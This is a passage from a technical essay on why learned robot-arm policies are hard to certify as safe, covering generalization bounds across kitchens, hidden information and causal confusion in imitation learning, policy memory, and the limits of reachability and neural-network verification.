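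Real robots have the same trouble, sometimes with changes that look easy in simulation. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 handed over a flower in 9 of 10 runs under normal conditions, but in only 5 under different lighting, 3 with extra flowers nearby and 2 against a new background. When π0.5 had to move a cucumber, placing a carrot beside the target reduced its successes from 9 runs to 4. Ten runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but a fall from nine successes to two is hard to attribute to chance.

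Most of these failures would only annoy the owner, but some would be dangerous near a person. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target bottle from the scene, the policy still reached for where the bottle normally stood. If a person has just lifted her cup to drink, her forearm may be where the cup was. Policies can also ignore instructions. When Fei and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the policies still tended to reach for the original one, so "leave the blue cup" might have no effect. Wang and colleagues warn against treating benchmark scores like theirs as safety certification, because the scores don't measure how close people are or how hard the robot hits things.

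### Why kitchens count and runs do not

Suppose that the makers freeze the policy and test it in $n$ kitchens, chosen independently and at random from the homes where the arm will work. They measure the share of runs that end in harm. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true average is likely to lie above the measured one. At 95% confidence, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

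With 200 kitchens the margin is about 9 percentage points. With five kitchens it is about 55 points.

The team can't close this gap by running the arm 40 times in each of the five kitchens. That also makes 200 runs, but $n$ is still five, because the runs in one kitchen share a table, a lamp and a camera position. Suppose the policy is dangerous in one kitchen out of five and harmless in the rest. The chance that five random kitchens include no dangerous one is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. In that case all 200 runs go well, and although the team has learned a lot about those five kitchens, it still knows almost nothing about how the policy would behave in a sixth. With 200 different kitchens, the chance of missing the problem is practically zero.

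The same holds for training data. The arm's 40,000 observation-action pairs may be a large sample for learning how to close a gripper around a cup, but they cover only one kitchen.

Even careful studies are small by this measure. Lin and colleagues tested in eight new environments, which gives a margin of 43 points. By this bound alone, an average success rate of 90% shows only that the true average is probably above 47%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest possible differences between kitchens. Tighter bounds exist, but none can replace testing in the places that were left out.

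### What PAC-Bayes bounds add

The Hoeffding margin applies only to kitchens not used to train the policy, so a team has to set aside some kitchens for testing. With PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), a team can use the same environments to tune a policy and to bound its performance in new ones. Ren, Veer and Majumdar applied these bounds to robots in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020).

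Their method has two stages. First, they train a network on demonstrations. The network takes an extra random input that selects among different ways of doing the task, so a probability distribution over this input amounts to a distribution over policies. They call the starting distribution $P_0$. They then run the robot in $N$ fresh environments, give each run a cost between 0 and 1, and adjust the distribution to a new one, $P$, that has a lower cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

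$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the $N$ environments and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in a new one. The KL term measures how far the tuning moved the distribution. It is needed because the team uses the same environments to tune the policy and to estimate its cost. The more closely the team fits the policy to the kitchens it has, the less the cost in those kitchens indicates about the cost in others.

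With 200 kitchens and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 13 points if the tuning changes nothing and 26 points if the KL term is 20. With five kitchens and the same KL term, the margin is over 100 points, so the bound is useless. Demonstrations do not appear in the formula and help only by providing a good starting distribution.

The method is attractive to a certifier because it needs no model of how kitchens work and allows for neural networks and camera images. If the team defines the cost as 1 for a run that harms someone and 0 otherwise, the bound covers harm directly. But someone must run the robot in all $N$ environments and record any harm. Ren, Veer and Majumdar could do this safely because they tuned their policies in simulation.

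The bound also requires the $N$ environments and the places of use to be independent draws from one distribution. The team doesn't have to know the distribution, but it does have to sample from it. Sampling only volunteers' homes may not do this, because volunteers probably have tidier kitchens than the average customer. If the company later sells the arm to care homes, a bound computed from private homes doesn't apply there. Vincent and colleagues make the same assumption for their statistical bounds, and note that even a sunset during testing can break it by changing the light between runs.

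The guarantee is also an average over kitchens. A 1% chance of harm could mean a 1% chance in every kitchen, or it could mean that the arm is safe in 99 kitchens and injures someone on every run in the hundredth.

### What follows from training once

Teams usually collect their demonstrations before they know which hazards matter. Suppose three months after the first sale, a customer's cat jumps onto the table and the arm sweeps it off along with a cup. None of the 200 demonstrations includes a cat. The company can record new demonstrations with a toy cat and retrain the policy, but retraining can change any of the network's weights, so the test results from the 200 kitchens may not hold for the new policy.

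Retraining on more varied data can help a great deal, but not equally with every kind of change. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied conditions. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. No measured category got worse. Developers still have to measure which problems the retraining solved.

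A change in training can also help with one task and hurt with another, so testing only one task can lead a team to choose the wrong policy for the other. *Ego Guidance* compares π0.5 with a policy that also learned from first-person videos of people. That policy did better than π0.5 at moving the cucumber under all three visual changes. But it did worse at handing over the flower under new lighting, succeeding 2 times in 10 compared with 5 for π0.5, and it failed every time when there were extra flowers nearby.

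Testing each new version in the same 200 kitchens becomes less informative each time. If the team has ten candidate policies ready before the tests begin and wants a bound that holds for all ten, the Hoeffding margin rises from 9 points to about 12, which is tolerable. But if the team looks at the failures in those kitchens, records demonstrations to fix them and retrains, the kitchens have become part of the training process. The simple margin no longer applies, and the team needs new kitchens to test the retrained policy.

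Moving a policy to a different robot raises a similar problem. Google DeepMind introduced a version of Gemini Robotics 2 that adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026) argues that safety evidence from one robot doesn't transfer to another along with the policy's weights, because a different arm or hand exerts different forces and can trap fingers in different places. Reichwein has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he runs a firm that advises on such transfers, but the physical point is easy to check. For example, the cup-clearing arm's six-centimetre stopping distance depends on its brakes, which differ from those of another arm.

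### Does training on thousands of hours change this?

A developer of large generalist policies could object that the example is out of date. Few people would now train a home robot on 67 minutes of data alone. They would start from a policy like π0, already trained on 10,000 hours of robot data that include many cups, lamps and tablecloths, and then train it on the 200 demonstrations. Counting combinations in those 200 therefore understates what the policy has learned. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5 in 2025, it showed the policy cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

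This objection is right about capability. A robot trained on narrow data can still succeed in some new rooms, and the improvement from π0 to π0.5 in the table is large. *WLA³* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 81.9% of real-robot runs, averaged over six tasks, with object positions, lighting and backgrounds that weren't in its training data. π0.5 succeeded in about 66% of runs in the same tests.

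These results still leave most of the certification problem unsolved. A robot that fails almost one run in five under new lighting or a new background has not been shown to work in a stranger's home, where everything changes at once. Both policies in the *WLA³* tests also had further training on demonstrations of the particular tasks, so they still depended on a small, specific data set despite their broad earlier training. Hours of data are also a poor measure of coverage. Ten thousand hours provide much information about the next building if they come from 2,000 buildings, but little if they come from 20.

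Broad training also makes it harder to tell what is new to the policy. An engineer can watch 200 demonstrations in just over an hour and confirm that none contains a cat. Nobody can watch 10,000 hours of training data, and even if a cat appears somewhere in it, that doesn't show that the arm will stop for one.

Some developers now improve their policies by reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises a task and is rewarded for success. Practice exposes the policy to the robot's own mistakes and recoveries, which demonstrations lack, but it improves performance mainly in the conditions where the robot practised. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a policy that learned from one demonstration to put a book in a caddy and succeeded in 37.3% of runs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 98.7%, but the improved policy succeeded in 2% of runs when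 a different kind of object replaced the book.

Results were more encouraging when the changes were smaller. On three other tasks, with objects moved by five centimetres, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 10.4% to 63.6%. A policy cloned from 50 demonstrations reached 79.3% without reinforcement learning, and its advantage grew when the objects moved further. Reinforcement learning can therefore partly substitute for varied data. It also needs a reward that penalises harm, and a robot can't safely learn by trial and error on a person.

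A maker that can't cover every kitchen can limit its claim to fewer of them. Suppose the company sells the arm only with its own table, lamp, tray, plastic cups and fixed camera, and an installer checks the setup. If this fixes seven of the ten factors, 27 combinations remain, and 200 well-planned demonstrations can show each one about seven times. Industrial robots have long avoided the problem this way, but it gives up much of what made a learned policy attractive. It also does less to limit variation in the behavior of the person at the table, who may lean forward, fall asleep or reach for the same cup as the arm.

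## What goes wrong when the robot cannot see what the demonstrator saw?

The company sells the arm with its own table, lamp and cups, so it controls much of what the cameras will show. But no camera on the arm can show how hot a drink is. If the demonstrator knows, perhaps because she made the tea, she will move a hot cup more slowly than a cold one, and the recording won't include her reason.

### States and observations

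Researchers describe this situation as a partially observed decision process. The state $s_t$ is everything about the world at decision $t$ that affects what happens next, including the temperature of the tea. The robot's action $a_t$ leads to a new state, with probabilities given by $T$. The robot receives only an observation $o_t$, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, write as an unknown function $f$ of the state. The policy chooses its action from the last $H$ observations:

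$$s_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_t=f(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,\dots,o_{t-H+1})$$

The function $f$ is many-to-one, so different states can produce the same observation. For example, a hot cup and a cold cup can look alike. If $H = 1$, the policy has to treat them the same way.

A robot arm could move a hot cup too fast for three reasons. Its sensors may not measure heat. The policy may use only the current image, when the camera showed somebody pouring from a steaming kettle a minute ago. Or the policy may rely on something that merely accompanied hot cups in the demonstrations, such as a saucer. The mistake looks the same in each case, but the repairs differ. The arm needs a heat sensor in the first case and memory in the second, while in the third the repair is sometimes to give the policy less information.

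### One hot cup in ten

Suppose each run involves one cup, one cup in ten is hot, and the cameras can't show which. The demonstrator moves hot cups at 0.05 metres a second and cold ones at 0.25. A clone that perfectly matches her action frequencies will move slowly 10% of the time, whether the cup is hot or cold. It will move a hot cup fast in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of runs and a cold cup slowly in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so it will pick the wrong speed in 18% of runs.

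The table compares this clone with three other policies. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choice of speed.

| Policy | Wrong speed | Hot cup moved fast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow in one run in ten, at random | 18% | 9% | 0.33 |
| Always fast | 10% | 10% | infinite |
| Always slow | 90% | 0% | infinite |
| Slow for hot cups only (needs to know the heat) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

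No policy limited to these cameras can get a loss below 0.33, so the random clone does as well as possible on the training objective. More demonstrations won't change this, because even two million recordings would contain the same mixture of speeds for the same images. A loss above zero isn't a warning either, since harmless variation, such as going left or right around a glass, also raises it.

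Of the policies the arm could run, only the one that always goes slowly is safe. Training steers away from that policy because it assigns no probability to going fast, which the demonstrator did in nine runs out of ten. Scoring policies by how often they match the demonstrator's choice would be no better, since that favours always going fast.

A policy that outputs a single best speed has the same problem in another form. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, take as the imitator's target the average of the expert's actions over whatever the expert knew, given the history $h_t$ that the imitator has:

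$$\pi_h(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(s_t,u_t)\mid h_t\right]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $u_t$ is what only the expert observed. This target minimises the squared error. For every cup, it is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.23 metres a second, which is nearly full speed.

Shao and colleagues also consider disturbances that neither the expert nor the recording reveals. Suppose a worn hand controller drags each command to the left for several decisions at a time. The drag shows up in the recorded positions, so a network trained on the history can learn to predict it and add it to its own commands. Their method avoids this by relying on history old enough that any drag present then has since died out. This requires an upper limit on how long such disturbances last.

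### When can imitation work at all?

Hidden information does not always matter, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for when it does, based on a diagram of causes and effects. The diagram for the cup has three boxes: heat, speed and harm. Arrows run from heat to speed, because the demonstrator slows down for hot cups; from heat to harm, because hot tea burns; and from speed to harm, because fast-moving cups spill.

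To apply the test, erase every arrow that leaves the action, which here is the one from speed to harm. Then look for a set $Z$ of the policy's inputs that leaves the action $X$ and the outcome $Y$ independent:

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)\quad\text{in the diagram without the arrows out of } X$$

If such a set exists, the robot can reproduce the demonstrator's results by copying how often she takes each action given $Z$. Otherwise, no method can guarantee those results from the recordings and the diagram alone. The cup example fails this test because speed and harm remain connected through heat, even given the camera image.

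Spill-proof lids remove the arrow from heat to harm in the causal diagram, so the cup example passes. The cloned policy still slows down for the wrong cups, but it does no more harm than the demonstrator did.

In an example from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, a drone films a motorway from above and records the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers respond to. In a version with numbers chosen to illustrate the problem, the driver always scores 1 and a perfect clone averages 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

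Imitation is sometimes possible even after a failed test, because the particular probabilities in the data can allow it where the diagram alone doesn't. There may also be a safe policy that doesn't imitate the demonstrator, such as moving every cup slowly. But somebody has to know that moving slowly is safe for cold cups too, which the recordings don't show.

A missing sensor may not matter if the others supply the same information. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) describe a driver who responds to car horns that the learner can't hear. With cameras facing every way, the learner can work out from the other cars when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver exactly. Without the side camera, no policy can score above 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

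The test also extends to sequences of actions, where checking each action separately isn't enough. In one example, the actions pass an older criterion for sequences, yet no policy can match the demonstrator. Sometimes the interaction between actions helps, because a later action can cancel the effect of an earlier mistake.

The diagram is the weak point for a certifier because the people who draw it will include heat only if they already suspect that heat matters.

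### Causal confusion

Now suppose that in the 200 demonstrations the hot drinks always came on saucers. The policy can see the saucers, so it can choose the right speed every time, and its loss on held-out recordings falls from 0.33 to nearly zero. In a home without saucers, it moves every cup fast, including the one in ten that is hot, which makes it slightly more dangerous than the random clone despite its lower loss. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations where the cup is always next to a bowl.

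Causal confusion occurs when a policy responds to something that accompanied the demonstrator's action instead of what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light learns to brake when it is on. This predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian. Masking the dashboard makes the policy drive better.

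To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave some simulated policies one extra input, the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this input was a small symbol on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered the validation loss but also the score.

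The same pattern appears in published results from a driving simulation. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than a policy without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 instead of 0.989. But when driving in the simulation, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

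Their remedy is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then search for the right subset. Each subset gives a candidate policy, and the search either asks the expert about situations where the candidates disagree or runs the candidates and scores them. Ten inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, although the search doesn't have to try them all. Running a candidate that ignores the wrong input is safe in Pong, but a robot that does this beside a person holding tea could hurt that person.

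### The copycat problem

Giving a policy past observations can help it remember the kettle, but they also reveal the previous action, and demonstrators usually continue what they were just doing. Suppose that in a demonstration the arm waits for 50 decisions while somebody drinks, then moves for the remaining 150. A policy that repeats the last recorded action gets 199 of the 200 decisions right. When that policy controls the arm, the arm never moves, because the previous action is always to wait.

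Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem and looked for it in six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but no velocities. They measured how well a simple network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and for a one-legged hopper the clone's prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. A two-legged walker fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some clones never got a cheetah-like runner moving.

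Adding a second, earlier observation still improved the average reward on five of the six robots, though the cloned policies stayed well short of the expert. Wen and colleagues did better by training the policy to discard information about the previous action unless it helped predict the next one. This raised the hopper's reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. They said their gains with camera images were not yet significant.

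The cup-clearing arm uses camera images, and Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied that case in a driving simulator in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They describe a copycat car that brakes late for a pedestrian, or doesn't brake at all, even though its training and validation losses are both low. They trained the part of the network that handles memory to predict the change in action rather than the action itself, so that repeating the last action doesn't help it. Their policy outperformed earlier remedies. For the arm, copying matters most when a hand enters its path and the right action changes suddenly, which rarely happens in the recordings.

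### Memory in newer policies

Diffusion policies seem to have the opposite fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test. They found that older regression policies still copied their own past actions, while the actions of diffusion policies depended on past actions far less than the demonstrators' did. They then trained diffusion policies to output the actions already taken as well as the next ones, which forces the network to keep track of its past.

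The extra training target was tested on four real tasks that need memory, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one. Policies without history succeeded in 15% of runs on average. Policies given 16 past observations but not the extra target almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. With the target, the average success rate was 70%.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) think researchers gave up on plain history too early. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often work if there are enough demonstrations and the network combines past images in a suitable way. The network design that Torne and colleagues used did badly in these tests, which may explain part of the earlier failure. A policy given 92 past observations and trained on 100 demonstrations reached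 a high success rate on a real robot that had to scoop marshmallows exactly twice and then press a button.

In Agarwal and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot had to move a block to the centre and later return it to where it started. Long-history policies that could handle the block usually remembered where to return it. The researchers therefore suspect that long-history policies fail mainly at manipulation, because they overfit when data are scarce. They add that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

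*BPP* (2026) also attributes the problem to the data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially and demonstrations cover few of them. Five cups can leave the table in 5! = 120 different orders, so 200 demonstrations show each order fewer than twice on average, even if the lamp and tablecloth stay the same. *BPP* reduces the problem by giving the policy only a few key frames, such as the moment a grasp failed. The policy then depends on those frames being detected correctly, and if the frame with the kettle is missed, the arm has to guess again.

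Other designs compress the robot's history. *Remember what you did?* (2026) trains a compact memory of the robot's own actions, which raised success from 0% to 70% on a task where the same image can require different motions. That memory could help the arm keep track of which cups it has already tried to lift, but would contain no record of the kettle. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) warns that learned compression can throw away details the robot needs later.

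Memory has made robots more capable, but it also makes them harder to test. A policy with memory may act differently at the same table depending on what happened earlier, so one run there no longer shows what it will do.

### Safety rules about things no sensor measures

Suppose the specification limits the arm to 0.05 metres a second whenever it moves a drink hotter than 60 °C. The rule is precise, and anyone with a thermometer can check it, but the robot's log contains only images and joint angles, not temperatures. Over 1,000 runs, the random clone breaks the rule about 90 times, and no analysis of the log can identify those runs. Some may end in a visible spill, but the rest look like ordinary successes.

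The same limit applies to any monitor or filter that uses only the robot's cameras. A hot cup and a cold one give it the same input, so it must respond to both in the same way. If it stops 95% of the fast-moving hot cups, it also stops 95% of the fast-moving cold ones. It can enforce the rule by treating every cup as hot and limiting its speed to 0.05 metres a second, but moving a cup half a metre then takes ten seconds instead of two.

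Test engineers can get around this limit by adding their own instruments. If they put a thermometer in every cup, they can count violations directly. But the count applies only to the mix of hot and cold cups in the test, and the thermometers are gone once the arm is in a customer's home. There are also quantities no instrument can measure, such as whether the person is about to reach for her cup.

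### Ways to get the missing information

An infrared sensor is the most direct fix for the cups. If it classifies hot and cold cups correctly 95% of the time and the policy follows it, the arm moves a hot cup fast in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of runs instead of 9%. It also slows down needlessly in 4.5% of runs. But the 200 existing recordings contain no heat readings, so the team has to collect new ones. The sensor can also miss scalding tea in an insulated mug, because the outside can stay cool. And the network could learn to rely on any added input for the wrong reason, as with the dashboard light, which is a reason to use the sensor in a separate speed rule instead of feeding it to the network.

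Touch could also help. A fingertip sensor can detect warmth, and the force needed to lift a cup indicates how full it is. But the robot gets this information only after the gripper has closed, in time to choose a speed but too late to avoid knocking the cup over. Current memory systems also tend to be designed for images. *MemER* (2025), which stores selected frames for tasks requiring minutes of recall, leaves touch and sound to future work.

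A robot can also act to gather information. In *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), a robot casts an object repeatedly, infers its surface friction from the results and adjusts its next attempts. The arm might lift a cup by a centimetre and pause, or hold its camera where steam would show. Ordinary demonstrations won't teach it to do this, because a demonstrator who already knows which cup is hot has no reason to check. Checking can also be risky, for example if the robot tilts a full cup beside somebody's hand.

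One way to get exploratory behaviour into the data is to hide some of the information from the demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) tested this on a real robot inserting pegs, where the demonstrators couldn't see the shape of the hole, and in a maze game where they saw only part of the maze. These demonstrators explored more than fully informed ones, and policies cloned from them did better on new tasks. However, what to hide has to be worked out for each task, and hiding too much can make the demonstrations nearly random.

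A team could extend the same idea by letting demonstrators see only what the robot's cameras show. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that imitation is always possible when the policy's inputs include everything that determined the demonstrator's action. To meet that condition, the team would also have to keep the demonstrator from watching the tea being made, or give the policy enough memory to use that event too. Restricting demonstrators also makes demonstrations harder to collect, as with the operator who couldn't work an egg beater without force feedback. Demonstrators who can't tell which cup is hot might move all of them slowly, or they might guess, and the policy would learn to do the same.

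## Why can the policy not simply be proved safe?

Testing the arm on 1,000 cups shows what happened with those cups, while a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test. The frozen policy seems well suited to proof because it is fixed arithmetic, and anyone with the weights can calculate its output for any input. But a proof of safety also has to cover what happens at the table, where people can get hurt.

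### What a proof has to include

Because the policy's actions affect what it sees next, the proof has to cover the whole closed loop of robot and surroundings. It needs five things:

1. Dynamics: equations that give the next state of the world from the current state and the robot's action.
2. A sensor map, which gives the sensor readings for each state.
3. Bounds on disturbances, such as worn brakes or a bumped table.
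4. A set of starting states.
5. A formal property, written in terms of the state. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) works with reach-avoid properties, which require the system to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region.

With these, an engineer can use reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the system could reach, then checks whether that set overlaps the forbidden region.

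### Braking on a straight line

Suppose the gripper moves in a straight line towards a hand lying still on the table. A distance sensor measures the gap to within 1 centimetre, and a simple controller brakes when the reading falls to 10 centimetres. The gripper moves at 0.20 to 0.25 metres per second. Its brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and slow it at 0.8 to 1 metre per second squared, depending on wear. The proof must show that the gap stays above 2 centimetres while the gripper is moving.

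- When the controller decides to brake, the true gap is between 9 and 11 centimetres.
- Before the brakes respond, the gripper travels at most 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 metres.
- While braking, it travels between 0.20² / (2 × 1) = 0.020 metres and 0.25² / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.039 metres.

The gripper therefore stops between 9 − 2.5 − 3.9 = 2.6 centimetres and 11 − 2 = 9 centimetres from the hand. This range covers infinitely many combinations of speed, wear and sensor error. All of it lies above 2 centimetres, so the property holds.

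The proof no longer holds if the hand approaches at 0.1 metres a second. Stopping takes up to 0.1 + 0.25 / 0.8 ≈ 0.41 seconds, and in that time the hand covers 4.1 centimetres, which is more than the 2.6 centimetres left. To allow for a hand moving at 1 metre a second, the controller would have to brake at a reading of about 51 centimetres. An arm with that rule would hardly ever move at a table where a person sits.

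For larger systems, software usually can't calculate the reachable set exactly, so it calculates a bigger set that is certain to contain it. Suppose a controller halves a deviation $x$ at each step by subtracting $0.5x$. A deviation between −1 and 1 centimetre shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Software that stores only ranges calculates $x - 0.5x$ as if the two terms were unrelated, so it adds the worst case of each and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true deviation is at most a thousandth of a centimetre, but the software's bound is about 58 centimetres.

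The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says that early attempts to combine neural networks with reachability tools often had large errors of this kind. Newer tools keep track of shared terms, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) says that classical reachability often scales poorly and gives loose bounds when the loop contains a neural network.

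### What is missing at the table

Better software would not be enough for the cup-clearing arm, because most of the inputs to the proof don't exist.

| Input | Braking on a line | Clearing cups |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | One equation for position and speed | Known for the arm's joints; unknown for cups, tea, cloth and people |
| Sensor map | True distance, give or take 1 cm | Whatever the cameras would show in any kitchen |
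| Disturbances | Braking between 0.8 and 1 m/s² | Wet handles, a bumped table, a cat |
| Starting states | A range of speeds and gaps | Every layout of the table and every posture of the person |
| Property | Gap above 2 cm while moving | No strikes, spills or broken glass, each still to be defined |

Contact is difficult because the equations change whenever two objects touch. A gripper and five cups make 15 pairs of objects. Each pair can be apart, stuck together or sliding, which gives up to 3¹⁵ ≈ 14 million combinations. Most are physically impossible, but the proof has to rule those out.

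Friction determines whether a cup stays in the gripper. A full 0.4-kilogram cup weighs about 3.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each of two fingers must press with at least 3.9 newtons to hold it. If spilt tea lowers the coefficient to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 9.8 newtons, which might break a thin glass. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. They add that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force, but a proof made before the robot is sold can't use that result.

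Simple physics can help prove that a liquid won't spill. Under a steady acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts to a slope of about 1 in 10. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises about 4 millimetres at one side, and sloshing can carry it higher. An engineer who knew how full the cup was could prove that it wouldn't spill, provided there was enough room below the rim.

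For people, the best available substitute for an equation is an assumed top speed. That leads straight back to the 51 centimetres.

The sensor map may be the hardest input to supply. For every state of the kitchen, the proof needs a set of images that is certain to include the one the camera would take. That image depends on details such as the lamp's glare, the pattern on the cloth and a sleeve that half hides a cup. If the set leaves out the real image, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot, but if it includes too many images, almost any network will output a dangerous action for at least one of them.

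### What neural-network verification proves

An engineer could leave the kitchen out and prove something about the network alone. Neural-network verification takes a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of acceptable outputs $\mathcal{Y}$ and tries to establish that

$$\pi(x)\in\mathcal{Y}\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal{X}$$

For example, $\mathcal{X}$ might be every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every command below 0.25 metres a second. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this kind of check step-wise verification when the network is a policy. It needs no model of the environment because it does not cover what happens after the action.

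Most verifiers push ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The network's nonlinear units make this difficult. A common one, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the possible inputs to a unit include both signs, the verifier can use a looser bound that covers both, or it can split the problem into two cases. Splitting thirty such units can produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. Many practical verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete. In principle they never prove a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one.

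*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running 13 tools on the same problems in July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table shows some of the results.

| Networks | Parameters | Input dimensions | Problems solved |
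|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 100% by three tools |
| Quadrotor controllers | 275 | 6 | 100% by two tools |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% by the overall winner |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% by the overall winner, 100% by one other tool |

The VGG-16 result shows that size alone doesn't make a network impossible to verify. But that set has only 18 problems, and in some of them only a single pixel varies. The transformers are more relevant, since models like π0 are built from transformers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters, over 40,000 times as many as these transformers.

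The perfect score on the transformers also calls for some caution, because the designers had removed nearly all problems with a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly claimed a proof would rarely be caught. ACT, the tool with the perfect score, gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The winner gave one, and another tool gave 94. A certifier who relied on such a tool would want a proof that a separate program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

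Training a network to be verifiable helps, but it has drawbacks. One of the competition's classifiers labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that it keeps the right label under changes of two brightness levels for 66.0%. Across six such classifiers, about 5% of attempted proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, and the cup-clearing arm gets up to 200 new images from each camera in every run.

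### Why a small pixel change is not a small physical change

In these image problems, "close" means that no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Physical changes rarely fit that definition. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view produces images 640 pixels wide, and someone knocks it by one degree. The whole picture shifts by about 11 pixels. Along the edge of a white cup on a dark table, some pixels may change by 150 brightness levels out of 255, so a proof that covers changes of only one or two levels does not apply to the shifted image.

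Allowing every pixel to change by up to 150 levels wouldn't help. The set would then contain the shifted image, but also a vast number of others, including some in which the cup has vanished, and no useful policy could respond safely to them all.

In 2022, Katz and colleagues avoided this problem for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They trained an image generator to stand in for the camera. It takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and it outputs an image. Connecting the generator to the controller creates one network with four inputs, so a verifier can cover a range of aircraft positions instead of a neighbourhood of pixels. Verifiers now handle networks like this easily. Ladner and colleagues include 60 problems based on the taxiing network, each of which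 involves checking whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools solved all 60.

The generator is the weakest part of the proof. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it applies to the real aircraft only if those images include what the real camera would see. It doesn't cover a shadow or puddle that the generator can't draw. A taxiway is also a simple scene. A generator for the cup-clearing arm would need inputs for each cup's position, material and contents, for the lamp and the cloth, and for the person's arms and clothing, and someone would have to show that no other input was needed.

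### Attempts on policies that generate actions

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to today's robot policies, and they keep the images out of the set calculation. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a flow-matching policy whose camera may shift after installation by up to one degree and one millimetre along each axis. The paper describes passing a set of images through a modern visual encoder as intractable, because the errors accumulate until the resulting set of actions is too large to be useful.

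They therefore freeze the encoder and compress its output to 32 numbers. They measure how far those numbers move when the simulated camera shifts, draw a box of that size around them, and pass the box through the small network that produces the actions. They train this network both to imitate the demonstrations and to keep the resulting set of actions small. To make the calculation tighter, they also replace some of the network's usual components with ones that are easier to bound.

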